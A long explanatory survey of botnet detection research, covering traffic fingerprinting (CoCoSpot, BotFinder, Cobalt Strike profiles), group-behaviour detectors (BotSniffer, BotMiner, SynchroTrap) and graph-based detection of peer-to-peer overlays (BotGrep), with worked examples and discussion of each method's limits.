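To compare two flows, CoCoSpot takes the difference in length at each position, divides it by the larger of the two lengths and averages the results. The two Virut flows differ by 0.07 and the two Palevo flows by 0.08, while the second Virut flow and the first Palevo flow differ by 0.57. The full comparison also uses the protocol and, for web traffic, the number of different characters in the query part of the address, which an observer can't see when the connection uses TLS.

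For training data, Dietrich and colleagues ran 34,387 malware files in a contained environment between February 2010 and December 2011. They picked out likely control flows by several signs, such as a single gap length making up at least half of the gaps between messages. After checking flows by hand, they kept 1,137 from 43 families.

CoCoSpot clustered its training flows into 91 groups. Some bot families span several groups, because their versions differ or because an idle bot sends shorter messages than a busy one. Each group's fingerprint is its average sequence of message lengths, with more weight on positions where the lengths hardly vary. CoCoSpot gives a new flow the label of the nearest group, unless the flow is further from that group's fingerprint than any of the group's training flows.

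The researchers tested the system on 87,655 other control flows and about 1.28 million flows that carried no known control traffic. The detection rate was above 95.6% for more than half of the families but below 50% for seven, mostly for lack of training data. The false-positive rate was below 0.1% for 88% of the families. The paper's abstract instead gives 88% as the share of control flows that CoCoSpot recognizes at that false-positive rate, so the overall detection rate is unclear.

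All the flows in the false-positive test also came from machines running malware. The test therefore shows that CoCoSpot can separate control traffic from other malware traffic, such as spam. It gives little evidence of how often CoCoSpot would mistake legitimate traffic, such as office email, for control traffic.

The Cycbot family had the worst false-positive rate, 1.93%. Some of its training flows contained error pages from broken control servers, so ordinary requests for missing pages matched the fingerprint. Dietrich and colleagues also had to drop four families whose message lengths were not distinctive enough. One of them, a peer-to-peer version of Zeus, added random padding to most messages before encrypting them, possibly to defeat this kind of analysis.

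### BotFinder and repeated connections

Many control connections are too short to have a distinctive packet pattern. In *Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic*, Oškera, Koumar and colleagues recorded the control traffic of 32 bot programs. The roughly 160,000 flows contained only 2,458 different sequences of packet lengths and directions, some of which also occurred in ordinary traffic. A series of connections between the same two machines gives an analyst more evidence than a single connection.

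BotFinder analyses such series using only flow records. It calculates five features for each series: the average gap between connections, their average duration, the average number of bytes in each direction, and the strongest frequency from a Fourier transform. Tegeler and colleagues trained it on six malware families, running an average of 32 samples of each for one or two days. In the resulting model of the spam bot Dedler, for example, the gaps are about 850 or 2,100 seconds and the connections last 0.2 or 10 seconds. BotFinder raises an alarm only if a series fits a model closely enough and matches on at least three features.

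In the main test, the researchers added bot traffic that they had not used in training to 84 days of traffic from a laboratory of about 80 computers. BotFinder detected 77% of the bot samples, with a false-positive rate of 5 in a million. It caught every sample of Banbra, which communicated at strictly regular intervals, but only 49% of Bifrose samples, whose behaviour varied more. The overall detection rate stayed above 60% even when the researchers randomly varied the bots' intervals by up to 100%.

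Tegeler and colleagues also ran BotFinder on 37 days of records from a large provider, where they didn't know which machines were infected. It raised 542 alarms, or about 15 a day. Public blacklists contained 56% of the outside addresses involved, which suggests that many of the alarms were real. Another 46 belonged to Apple, and the researchers counted those as false positives. They acknowledge that a mail client could match a bot's model by chance if it polled at the same interval and transferred similar amounts of data. They propose that the administrator exempt the mail server.

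An operator can evade BotFinder by changing servers after every ten connections or so, because no series of connections to one server then grows long enough to analyze. The operator has to pay for new domains and addresses, and the bots need a way to find the next server. The researchers partly countered this tactic by joining short series with similar features.

Oškera and colleagues also analyzed series of connections, and almost every series they flagged was control traffic. They detected more than 90% of the control series in their own long recordings, but often less than 60% in an older collection with short recordings. The high precision should be treated with some caution because they recorded the bots in a laboratory and the ordinary traffic on a provider's network, and they warn that this difference may have affected the timing.

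### Cobalt Strike in disguise

Cobalt Strike is harder to recognise because its users can change how its traffic looks. A configuration file called a malleable profile sets the check-in interval, the random delay and the form of the requests, which can imitate those of a popular website. Parssegny and colleagues tested the default profile and profiles that imitate Amazon, the burger chain Smashburger and the code library jQuery.

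The control traffic was generated on virtual machines. The comparison traffic came from scripted visits to the real sites and mixed traffic from three universities' collections. The best practical feature set tested came from version 9 of NetFlow, a common format for flow records. The set includes packet and byte counts in each direction, the sizes of the smallest and largest packets the client sent, and some connection flags.

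The researchers left out connection duration, even though it improved the scores. Their control server was on the same virtual network as its victim, while the ordinary traffic crossed the real internet, so the model could have learned to use duration to recognize laboratory traffic rather than the control channel. They also dropped two flags because these mainly distinguished the Windows machines in the attack from the Linux machines in the ordinary traffic.

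The main results for encrypted web traffic were:

| Cobalt Strike profile | Ordinary traffic in the test | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Visits to Amazon | 99% | 98% |
| Amazon | Mixed | 99% | 87% |
| Smashburger | Visits to Smashburger | 100% | 100% |
| Smashburger | Mixed | 100% | 91% |
| Default | Mixed | 100% | 95% |

Parssegny and colleagues give no false-positive rate, but their counts allow an estimate. They tested the Amazon profile on mixed traffic containing 160 control flows and 74,019 ordinary ones. A precision of 99% means one or two false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 4% if only one flow in a million were control traffic.

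The disguise failed partly because it didn't change which way most of the data flowed. An Amazon customer receives much more than they send, while an infected computer uploads stolen files and the output of commands. Empty check-ins also had a recognisable minimum size. A profile that imitated cloud backups or video calls might hide the uploads better, but the researchers have not tested one.

On recordings of real attacks from 2023, the method worked almost perfectly for an attack that used a jQuery profile, but did worse on four encrypted recordings that matched none of the profiles in its training data. New models trained on those four recordings reached detection rates of 87 to 97%. The method can therefore detect traffic disguised with a profile it was trained on, but an attacker who writes a new profile is more likely to evade it.

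### One fingerprint, many operators

A matching fingerprint identifies a kind of software, sometimes down to its configuration. Dietrich and colleagues found that control protocols seldom change much during a botnet's lifetime, so a fingerprint can remain useful after the operator moves to a new server and lists of known addresses become obsolete.

Recognising a control channel by its timing and packet sizes doesn't identify the operator, because many people can run the same program. Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, published data on more than 128,000 copies of Cobalt Strike's client program, collected from over 24,000 servers. Parssegny and colleagues found 827 instances in this data that imitated Smashburger, but they used only three distinct profiles. One group may have run many servers, or several groups may have copied the same profiles. Cobalt Strike remains in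 use, and abuse.ch's *win.cobalt_strike*, a public list of signs of infection, had entries as recent as September 2026.

Different fingerprints don't prove different operators. Dietrich and colleagues describe a bot that used two control channels with two separate servers, and Virut existed in versions with entirely different protocols.

Traffic correctly matched to Cobalt Strike may come from a criminal or from a security firm hired to test the company's defences. Both may use the same profile and produce the same traffic, so the analyst has to ask whether anyone ordered a test.

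## Machines that behave alike

A fingerprint only recognises software that an analyst has already studied. Comparing machines with one another avoids that limit. If twenty campus computers exchange the same amounts of data on the same kind of schedule, an analyst can notice the resemblance without knowing what program they run. The argument from resemblance to a botnet has four steps:

1. The bots in a botnet run the same program.
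2. Machines that run the same program produce similar traffic.
3. Unrelated machines rarely produce traffic that similar.
4. A group of machines with very similar traffic is therefore probably one botnet.

Bots in the same botnet may behave differently, because an operator may run several versions of a bot at once or assign different tasks to different parts of the botnet. Gu and colleagues designed BotMiner to detect each part as a separate group, so an analyst may count one botnet as several.

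Machines that run the same program don't always produce similar traffic. *A Graph-Based Machine Learning Approach for Bot Detection* (2019) calls BotMiner's assumption of similar traffic an oversimplification, because newer malware such as Mirai randomizes its communication patterns. Other programs on an infected computer can also obscure the bot's traffic, especially if the detector looks at everything the computer sends.

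Unrelated machines behave alike fairly often. In *PeerClean*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues mixed the traffic of 14 bots from three peer-to-peer botnets into a day of campus traffic, then grouped about 1,100 machines each hour by the sizes and timing of their flows. Bots from different botnets never ended up in the same group, but innocent machines did end up in groups with bots. The groups containing the four Kelihos bots had an average of 12 innocent members, so only about a quarter of their members were infected.

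Yan and colleagues concluded that flow features alone could not reliably separate the bots. They added measures of how each group's members connected to other machines, and the system then found all 37 groups that contained bots and wrongly flagged two of the 545 groups without bots. But it had trained on the same bots' traffic from earlier in the day, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise a new botnet.

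Even a correct match only shows that machines run the same program, which may be harmless or, like Cobalt Strike, have many operators.

### BotSniffer and repeated rounds

BotSniffer, which Gu, Zhang and Lee published in 2008 shortly before BotMiner, looks for machines that respond together. It groups machines that contact the same server and port, and divides time into rounds. In each round it counts the machines in a group that respond, either by sending a message to the server or by starting an activity such as scanning or spamming. If more than half respond, it treats the round as evidence of a botnet.

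BotSniffer can also check whether the responses have similar content. Choi and Lee (2012), in *Identifying botnets by capturing group activities in DNS traffic*, note that this check matches strings of text, so bots can defeat it by encrypting their messages. Encryption still leaves the timing of the responses visible.

A single round is weak evidence because people in a chat channel don't act independently, and one remark can draw several replies. If the members of an innocent group did act independently, each with a 20% chance of responding in any round, more than half of a group of four would respond in 2.7% of rounds, and more than half of a group of ten in 0.6%. A more cautious assumption might be that innocent groups produce a crowded round 30% of the time and botnets 80%.

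BotSniffer combines the rounds with a sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s. It calculates

Λ = Πᵢ P(Yᵢ | botnet) / P(Yᵢ | innocent)

where Yᵢ records whether round i was crowded. With the rates above, each crowded round multiplies the ratio Λ by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each quiet round multiplies it by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The test raises an alarm when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the group when Λ falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the false-positive rate that the analyst will tolerate and β is the tolerated share of missed botnets. If α is 1% and β is 5%, the two limits are 95 and about 0.05.

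| Rounds so far | Ratio Λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crowded | 2.7 | Keep watching |
| 4 crowded | 51 | Keep watching |
| 5 crowded | 135 | Botnet |
| 6 crowded, 1 quiet | 103 | Botnet |
| 3 quiet | 0.02 | Innocent |

The chosen error rates hold only if the assumed 30% is right and the rounds are independent. A group of computers that run the same scheduled job may produce a crowded round every time, in which case more rounds only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

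Choi and Lee's BotGAD system applies the same test to domain lookups. For each domain, it builds a table with a row for every address and a column for every time window, and enters a 1 where an address looked up the domain in that window. It then compares neighbouring columns using cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap. If four bots look up a domain in one window and three of them do so in the next, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 3), or 0.87. If a website has four visitors in each window but only one of them returns, the similarity is 0.25. BotGAD needs only lookup records, and can process an hour of a large provider's lookups in a few minutes.

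### How BotMiner compares traffic

BotSniffer mainly finds botnets with a central server, because it starts by grouping machines that contact the same destination. BotMiner does not require a shared destination. It first discards incomplete connections and connections to the most popular websites. It then merges all of a day's connections that have the same protocol, source address, destination address and destination port. In the office example, computer A's 288 daily check-ins with server X would become one merged flow.

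BotMiner measures four quantities for each merged flow. For A's check-ins they would be:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Connections per hour | 12 |
| Packets per connection | 12 |
| Bytes per packet | About 153 |
| Bytes per second | 920, if each connection lasts two seconds |

These quantities usually vary over the day. The first stage of clustering uses only the mean and variance of each, which gives eight numbers per merged flow. An algorithm called X-means groups flows with similar numbers and determines the number of clusters automatically. This stage needs so little computation that it can run on all of the day's traffic.

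The second stage splits each coarse cluster using 52 numbers, 13 for each of four quantities. BotMiner divides each quantity's range into 13 intervals, based on its distribution across the whole day's traffic, and counts how often a flow falls into each interval. These counts can separate flows that have the same mean and variance. Over a day, one computer might alternate between 6 and 18 connections an hour, while another makes 12 in most hours, none in three hours and 24 in another three. Both have a mean of 12 and a variance of 36, but their counts per interval differ.

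None of the 52 numbers identifies the destination. Two bots that contact different servers, or different peers in a peer-to-peer network, can therefore end up in the same cluster.

### How BotMiner adds evidence of attacks

BotMiner's second monitor logs scanning, spamming, attempts to exploit other machines, and downloads of Windows programs. BotMiner groups scanning machines by the ports they scan, puts all spamming machines in one group, and groups machines whose downloads begin with the same data. It discards any group with only one machine.

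BotMiner then gives each machine h a score based on how much its groups overlap:

s(h) = Σ w(Aᵢ) w(Aⱼ) |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ| + Σ w(Aᵢ) |Aᵢ ∩ Cₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Cₖ|

The A's are activity groups that contain h, the C's are traffic clusters that contain it, and w is a weight that can be higher for serious activities such as spamming. The first sum compares pairs of groups for different activities, and the second compares activity groups with traffic clusters.

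Suppose machines 1 to 5 have similar traffic, machines 2, 3, 4 and 6 scan the same port, and machines 2, 3 and 4 send spam. With all weights set to 1, machine 2 scores 3/4 for the overlap between scanning and spamming, 3/6 for scanning and traffic, and 3/5 for spamming and traffic. Its total is 1.85. Machine 1 gets no score because it has done nothing suspicious.

In the tests, Gu and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and the alarm threshold to 0. A machine therefore exceeded the threshold if it belonged to any activity group and any traffic cluster, however small the overlap between the two. The last step sorted these machines into botnets, putting together those that shared activity groups and at least one traffic cluster.

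Much of the activity evidence goes beyond traffic structure. The monitor has to read payloads to match exploit signatures and compare downloaded programs, and one sign of spamming is the kind of DNS query a machine sends. If attackers encrypt their exploits and downloads, the monitor loses the payload evidence, but flow records still show scanning and connections to many outside mail servers. The list of popular websites also comes from outside the traffic.

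The first sum in the score doesn't use traffic similarity, so BotMiner can report machines that scan and spam together even if their control traffic has nothing in common.

### Eight botnets and ten ordinary days

To measure detection, the researchers added one botnet at a time to the second day of their campus traffic. They assigned each bot the address of a randomly chosen campus machine, so the machine appeared to produce both ordinary and bot traffic.

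| Botnet | Source of the traffic | Bots | Bots found | Innocent machines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot (chat) | Modified bot in a virtual network | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sdbot (chat) | Modified bot in a virtual network | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Spybot (chat) | Modified bot in a virtual network | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Unnamed chat botnet | Real botnet, recorded in 2004 | 259 | 258 | 0 |
| Web botnet 1 | Imitation, with check-ins about every 5 minutes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
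| Web botnet 2 | Imitation, with random waits of 0 to 10 minutes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Storm (peer-to-peer) | Real bots, recorded in late 2007 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Nugache (peer-to-peer) | Real bots, recorded in late 2007 | 82 | 82 | 0 |

BotMiner found 372 of the 374 bots. Its precision was lower for the small botnets, at 67% when it found four bots and 60% when it found three. Both times it wrongly flagged the same two innocent machines, which it had also flagged when the researchers tested that day's traffic without a botnet.

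The near-perfect detection rate is stronger evidence for the traffic clustering than for the complete system. The three real botnets supplied 354 of the bots, but their recordings didn't contain full evidence of attacks. The 2004 recording contained only control traffic, so the researchers assumed that the scanning would have formed an activity group. They had disabled spamming in the Storm recording for legal reasons, so they relied on a separate run in which Storm sent large amounts of spam.

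The ordinary traffic shows why BotMiner needs a second kind of evidence. On the second day, filtering and merging reduced 29.6 million connections to about 131,000 merged flows, which formed 2,897 fine clusters. Two other detectors had found no bots in this traffic, so the researchers believed it contained none. If they were right, every cluster came from harmless traffic. The activity monitor logged 5,434 events that day, but only one group of machines shared an activity, and the cross-check produced one false alarm.

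Over the ten days, BotMiner falsely flagged about 0.5% of the machines active on an average day. It produced 14 false groups in total and none on three of the days. Many of the false alarms came from people downloading ordinary software from sites that weren't on the list of popular websites. Gu and colleagues suggest inspecting the whole downloaded file to reduce these errors, which would make BotMiner depend even more on content.

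### A flash crowd

A flash crowd forms when many people visit a website at once. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) studied two. During a television show, 34,349 clients sent 9.2 million requests to its play-along website in 100 minutes. The other crowd followed the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election, and its requests surged within a few tens of seconds. Each crowd's clients contacted one server at the same time and for the same purpose, although no operator coordinated them.

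The researchers compared these crowds with traffic from Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001. They grouped clients by network and measured the share of networks that had contacted the website before the surge. It was 43% for the television crowd and 83% for the election crowd, but between 0% and 14% for Code Red at the four sites where they could measure it. People were more likely to come from networks that already had visitors to the site, whereas the worm's victims were scattered across the internet.

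In the flash crowds, each client also sent fewer requests than usual, probably because the server had slowed down and people had to wait for pages, while machines infected by Code Red kept sending a fixed number. The infected machines had no operator either, so their close resemblance was evidence of shared malware but not of a botnet.

These differences are easiest to see from the website, which has a record of earlier visitors. They may be less useful now that botnets contain millions of home devices, since the large home networks where a site's visitors come from are likely to contain bots too. Saravanan, Shanmuganathan and Palanichamy (2013) consider the harder case of an attack that imitates ordinary requests during a flash crowd, and argue that flow characteristics alone are not enough to detect it.

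Membership over time is another clue. Choi and Lee observe that botnets keep roughly the same members from one round to the next, while ordinary groups keep changing. A crowd drawn by a news event would therefore produce low similarity between neighbouring columns in BotGAD's tables. BotMiner would probably ignore such a crowd, because reading the news is not suspicious. But people downloading a new game would all fetch the same program and could form an activity group.

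### A managed office network

A company might have 200 identical laptops that each contact an outside management service every half hour. One evening, they all download the same program from it. The laptops run the same software, the same servers control them, and they act together on command.

The criteria that distinguish a flash crowd from a botnet make this office look like a botnet. Its membership is stable and its activity is periodic, two of the properties Choi and Lee use to tell botnets from ordinary groups. Because the laptops share a schedule, they can also act together in round after round of BotSniffer's test. BotMiner would probably put their traffic in the same cluster and their downloads in the same activity group, and could then report all 200 as a botnet.

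An administrator can prevent the alarm by exempting the management service. The exemption needs regular review, because an attacker who took over the service could send malware to every laptop through traffic that the detector ignores. If the management server is inside the office, BotMiner doesn't examine its connections to the laptops, because it analyzes only traffic from inside machines to outside ones.

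### Synchronised accounts at Facebook

Large online services can apply the same idea to accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. Two actions match if they happen at about the same time and involve the same object, such as a source address or a page that both accounts "like". The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of actions, counting each matched pair as one action. If one account performs 10 actions, another performs 8, and 6 actions from each match, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5.

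SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold and treats each connected set as a group. Two members of a group may therefore have little in common, as long as a chain of similar accounts connects them. Facebook kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, because its security team found that nearly all the accounts in groups of that size were malicious.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap detected more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and found a precision of at least 99% for each type of action. In the three applications where a comparison was possible, Facebook's other defences had missed more than 70% of the accounts. The precision figure applies only to large groups, and there is no estimate of how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

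These accounts could behave alike without running the same program. Cao and colleagues suggest that the synchrony comes partly from the attackers' business constraints. An attacker has a limited number of machines and must deliver a set number of followers or "likes" to customers by a deadline. The accounts therefore tend to act from the same addresses or on the same targets within a short time.

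### When members vary their behaviour

Random behaviour doesn't necessarily hide a group. The bots in the second web botnet waited a random time between zero and ten minutes before each check-in, but BotMiner found all four. If every wait in that range is equally likely, each bot averages about 12 connections an hour and usually makes between 8 and 16. The exact times differ from bot to bot, but the distributions look much the same over a day.

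Bots are harder to group if each one has its own average interval and its own range of message sizes. They can also add random packets and padding, or imitate the traffic of the computer's user. *Enhanced PeerHunter* (2018) suggests countering padding by measuring other features, such as flow durations and the delays between packets, but an operator can vary those too. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that randomization and imitation limit all traffic-based detection. The same problem arises with groups of AI accounts that vary their output.

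Operators can also disguise the attacks. A bot that scans one machine an hour or sends one spam message a day may escape the activity monitor, but is much less useful to its operator. If bots wait several days before carrying out an order, their control traffic and their attacks fall on different days, and BotMiner's daily analysis can't connect them. Comparing several days at once would help, but would also produce more false alarms.

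Accounts can spread out their actions in the same way. Cao and colleagues prove that SynchroTrap limits how many accounts can act on one object without detection, however many the attacker controls. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. For one-hour windows over a week, both lengths that the paper uses as examples, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true maximum may be far lower, but the proven limit is too high to be useful. In practice, customers' deadlines and the cost of additional addresses are more likely to hold attackers back.

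Giving each bot its own orders through its own channel would remove the resemblance that BotMiner relies on. Gu and colleagues exclude such bots from their definition of a botnet and argue that operators rarely work this way. But an operator only needs to avoid giving the same orders to bots behind the same monitor, which takes extra effort but leaves the rest of the botnet unchanged. Combining records from monitors on many networks could still reveal the group.

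For bots with individual orders, the researchers recommend BotHunter, an earlier system that examines one machine at a time. It looks for the usual sequence of events in an infection, so it may find the infected machines, but it can't show that they have the same operator.

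## The shape of peer-to-peer networks

Bots that keep different schedules and pad their messages differently can escape a detector that looks for similar behaviour, but in a peer-to-peer botnet they still have to exchange messages with one another. Jelasity and Bilicki (2009), in *Towards Automated Detection of Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, argue that this makes the network's structure a promising target for detection. A bot can imitate another program or behave at random, but its connections still reveal part of the overlay, the pattern of links that members keep with one another over the ordinary internet.

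### A botnet without a centre

Sality first appeared in 2003 and later became a peer-to-peer botnet. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company and law enforcement agencies disrupted it on 31 August 2026, when it had more than 15,000 infected machines. Each bot kept a list of peers that it checked every 40 minutes. No single server took part in all these exchanges.

If 10,000 bots each keep links with 20 others, each machine gains only 20 edges in the communication graph. An office computer may contact that many servers in an hour, so an analyst who ranks machines by their number of contacts won't notice the bots.

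The links between bots stand out only when the analyst looks at them together. Most ordinary computers contact servers and seldom contact each other, so their traffic forms overlapping stars around popular servers, whereas bots in a peer-to-peer network link to each other. Their operator wants commands to reach every bot in a few steps and the network to keep working after defenders remove many bots. Networks that meet both requirements have an unusual shape, which the analyst can measure with random walks.

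### Random walks and fast mixing

A random walk on a graph starts at one node and at each step follows a randomly chosen link from its current node. After enough steps, the chance of finding the walk at a given node usually settles at a fixed value proportional to that node's number of links, regardless of where the walk started. These chances make up the stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps a walk needs to get close to it. A graph is fast-mixing if its mixing time grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of nodes.

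If 16 nodes, numbered 0 to 15, form a ring and each links only to its two neighbours, a walk from node 0 can reach only nodes 14, 15, 0, 1 and 2 within two steps. If nodes that are 2, 4 or 8 places apart are also linked, the walk can reach any node within two steps. For example, it can reach node 11 by going back four places and then one more.

| Links | Contacts per node | Nodes within two steps, counting the start | Chance of being back at the start after two steps | Chance of being at any other given node |
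|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 2 | 5 | 50% | 25% for two nodes, 0 for the rest |
| Distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 7 | 16 | 14% | 4% to 8% |

A perfectly mixed walk would have a 6.25% chance of being at each node, and a walk on the second network is already fairly close to that after two steps.

The difference is larger in bigger networks. On a plain ring of 8,192 machines, a 13-step walk can end at no more than 27 of them. If the machines also link to those at every power-of-two distance around the ring, up to 4,096, each has 25 contacts and can reach any other within 13 steps. Jelasity and Bilicki model a botnet as the second kind of ring, a simplified version of the well-known peer-to-peer design Chord.

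### How BotGrep finds the overlay

*BotGrep* (Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues, 2010) searches for fast-mixing overlays inside ordinary traffic. Its algorithm requires only the communication graph, not packet sizes, times or content.

Bots are hard to find because they run on computers that people also use. Every bot has links to websites and mail servers, so an analyst can't separate the botnet from the rest of the graph by cutting a few edges. BotGrep narrows the search in three stages.

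**Prefiltering.** BotGrep starts a short random walk with equal probability at every node and calculates qᵢ, the chance that the walk ends at node i. It then computes

sᵢ = (qᵢ / dᵢ)^(1/r)

where dᵢ is the node's number of links and r is 100 in the experiments. In a fully mixed graph, qᵢ/dᵢ is the same for every node. After a short walk, members of a fast-mixing overlay should already have similar values, while the values elsewhere still vary.

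For example, in a star with one server and nine clients, the server holds 90% of the probability after one step, or 0.1 per link, and each client holds about 0.011 on its single link. In an overlay where every node has the same number of links, the values are equal. Taking the hundredth root reduces the influence of hubs such as popular servers by shrinking a hundredfold difference to less than 5%. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups nodes with similar values.

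The clusters still contain ordinary machines, so BotGrep separates the overlay from them in each cluster using a modified version of SybilInfer, an algorithm for finding fake accounts in social networks. It runs many short random walks from every node and records where they start and end. A step from node i to a neighbour j has probability min(1/dᵢ, 1/dⱼ), where d is a node's number of neighbours. This stops hubs from attracting more walks than other nodes, so well-mixed walks should end at all members of an overlay about equally often.

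BotGrep uses this expectation to score possible sets of overlay members. If 40 walks end among four nodes, ten at each fits well, while 37 at one node and one at each of the others fits poorly. There are too many possible sets to score them all, so the algorithm samples sets in proportion to their probability. It keeps the nodes that appear in more than half of the samples, and can then repeat the process on those nodes.

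**Validation.** BotGrep uses three kinds of test to decide when to stop dividing the graph. The first uses conductance, the chance that a random walk inside a set of nodes leaves it at the next step. For half of the plain 16-node ring, 2 of the 16 possible steps lead out, a conductance of 0.125. With the longer links, 22 of 56 steps lead out, or 0.39. Low conductance means a bottleneck separates two parts of the graph, so BotGrep should keep dividing it.

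The second compares the walk's distribution with that of an ideally mixed network. The third checks that members have similar numbers of links, because a star can also mix quickly. It divides the standard deviation of the link counts by their mean, which gives 0 for both versions of the 16-node ring and about 35 for a server with 5,000 clients.

In an example run, Nagaraja and colleagues hid an overlay of 10,000 bots in a graph of 104,426 nodes. Prefiltering produced ten clusters. The researchers examined one with 17,576 nodes, assuming that a defender would already know a few bots and could use them to choose the cluster. Three rounds of separation left 10,143 nodes, of which 9,905 were bots, so BotGrep found 99% of the botnet with 98% precision. The final group had a conductance of 0.9, while all the earlier ones were below 0.5.

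### Synthetic botnets in backbone traffic

These tests used two graphs of real background traffic. One came from a day of flow records collected in October 2009 on Abilene, a US research network. Its nodes were blocks of 256 addresses because the operator had removed the last part of each address for privacy. The other, with 3.8 million nodes, came from traffic that the research organisation CAIDA recorded on commercial backbone links in January 2009.

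The botnets were artificial. The researchers picked nodes at random and added the links that a particular overlay design would create. They then repeated the tests after removing 40% of the botnet's links, because they estimated that the largest internet providers together carry about 60% of the paths between Storm bots. These are the results for 10,000 bots in the Abilene graph:

| Overlay | How machines choose their links | Detected / false positives, all links | Detected / false positives, 40% of links removed |
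|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | Distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on around a ring | 98.1% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.13% |
| de Bruijn | Drop the first digit of the machine's number and add any digit at the end, so 1234 links to 2340 through 2349 | 97.7% / 0.12% | 96.7% / 0.17% |
| Kademlia, the basis of Storm | Contacts at many distances from the machine's own number | 97.9% / 0.10% | 97.9% / 0.19% |
| LEET-Chord | A ring whose members share their long links | 99.0% / 0.42% | 98.2% / 0.58% |

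Missing links made little difference in most tests, presumably because each bot had enough links left. The worst result was for a Chord botnet of only 100 members, where detection fell from 97% to 91%. An observer on a single network may see much less than 60% of an overlay, a point *Botnet detection revisited* (2013) makes about providers' edge routers.

Sampling flow records may hinder the detection of peer-to-peer networks less than it hinders the detection of short connections. When Nagaraja and colleagues replayed recorded Storm traffic and sampled one packet in 500, every link between bots appeared within 50 minutes. But Storm bots sent many messages, and the researchers warn that sampling can miss quieter control traffic.

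The number of false positives depended mainly on the size of the botnet. In the CAIDA graph, BotGrep found 99.8% of a 100,000-bot Kademlia network with a false-positive rate of 0.19%. It wrongly flagged about 7,100 other nodes, so 93% of the nodes it flagged were bots. Starting the walks only from known bots reduced the false-positive rate to 0.05%, or about 1,900 nodes. Researchers can get known bots from a honeynet, a group of computers they deliberately expose to infection.

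BotGrep also did better overall than three methods of community detection, which divide a graph into groups whose members are linked more densely to each other than to the rest. On Chord networks hidden in 2,000-node graphs, BotGrep wrongly flagged 0.8% of innocent nodes and missed 7% of bots, while the other methods wrongly flagged 4% to 8% and missed 10% to 20%. Those methods are designed to find groups that are only weakly connected to the rest of the graph, and bots have too many outside contacts to form such groups.

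### Escaping detection by mixing slowly

An operator could avoid detection by BotGrep by choosing an overlay that mixes slowly. But a slowly mixing overlay has bottlenecks, and defenders can cut the botnet into pieces by removing the machines at a bottleneck. Commands also take longer to spread.

LEET-Chord is a compromise, based on a method that Jelasity and Bilicki suggested future botnets might use to hide. Neighbouring bots on the ring form small groups, and each bot uses only one of its group's long links. A bot that needs a different link first passes its message along the ring to the one that uses that link. As a result, each bot communicates with about four others on average, however large the botnet grows.

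In the tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, LEET-Chord caused more false positives in the Abilene graph than the other designs, but BotGrep still found nearly all its members. LEET-Chord was also much less resilient than Chord when machines failed. These results support the argument that hiding an overlay weakens it, though Nagaraja and colleagues leave open whether a design could be both resilient and hard to detect.

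### Real overlays are less regular

The four test designs are all structured overlays, in which a machine's number determines which others it should link to. In an unstructured overlay, bots collect contacts more freely and pass information from neighbour to neighbour. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues reviewed eight families of peer-to-peer botnets and found that only Storm was structured. Most academic work had concentrated on structured overlays, which operators had largely stopped using.

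BotGrep might still work on unstructured botnets, because networks with random links can also mix quickly. A bigger problem is that some bots have far more links than others. Rossow and colleagues found that 60 to 87% of the bots they listed were behind address translation, proxies or firewalls, so the few publicly reachable bots handle most of the contacts. On one day in November 2012, 912,090 addresses from one Sality network contacted the researchers' monitoring machine, but only 8,244 answered when contacted. CrowdStrike calls Sality's reachable bots "super peers" and the backbone of the network.

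This could affect BotGrep. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bots are reachable, and each of the other 9,900 keeps links with ten of them. The reachable bots have 990 links each, and the standard deviation of the number of links, divided by the mean, is 4.9. In the example run with the de Bruijn overlay, this ratio was below 1 for the final group and above 4.6 for every group that BotGrep had to divide further. A limit based on that run would reject this botnet, but a much looser limit would admit more of the star-shaped groups that ordinary servers create.

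Many peer-to-peer botnets also use some central servers, for instance to collect stolen data. Rossow and colleagues include Storm and Zeus among them. Traffic can converge on these servers even though the overlay has no convergence point, as the KadNap investigation showed.

### Lawful peer-to-peer networks

The main objection to BotGrep is that it finds structured overlays, whether or not they belong to botnets. File-sharing programs also need to find data quickly and cope with members that disappear, so they use the same designs. Lumen lists BitTorrent, the privacy network I2P and the cryptocurrency network Ethereum among the systems that use Kademlia. Nagaraja and colleagues accept that BotGrep will flag file-sharing networks. Their tests didn't include a lawful overlay alongside the botnet, so the low false-positive rates don't show how well an analyst could tell the two apart.

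They propose checking a random sample of the overlay's members against other evidence, such as spam blacklists and attacks on honeynets. If these members misbehave significantly more often than other machines, the analyst can label the overlay a botnet. The check can work even if this evidence identifies only a small share of the bots. Suppose an overlay has 10,000 members, all of them bots, and a blacklist contains 3% of them, compared with 1% of machines in general. A sample of 1,000 members would contain about 30 listed machines instead of the expected 10, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

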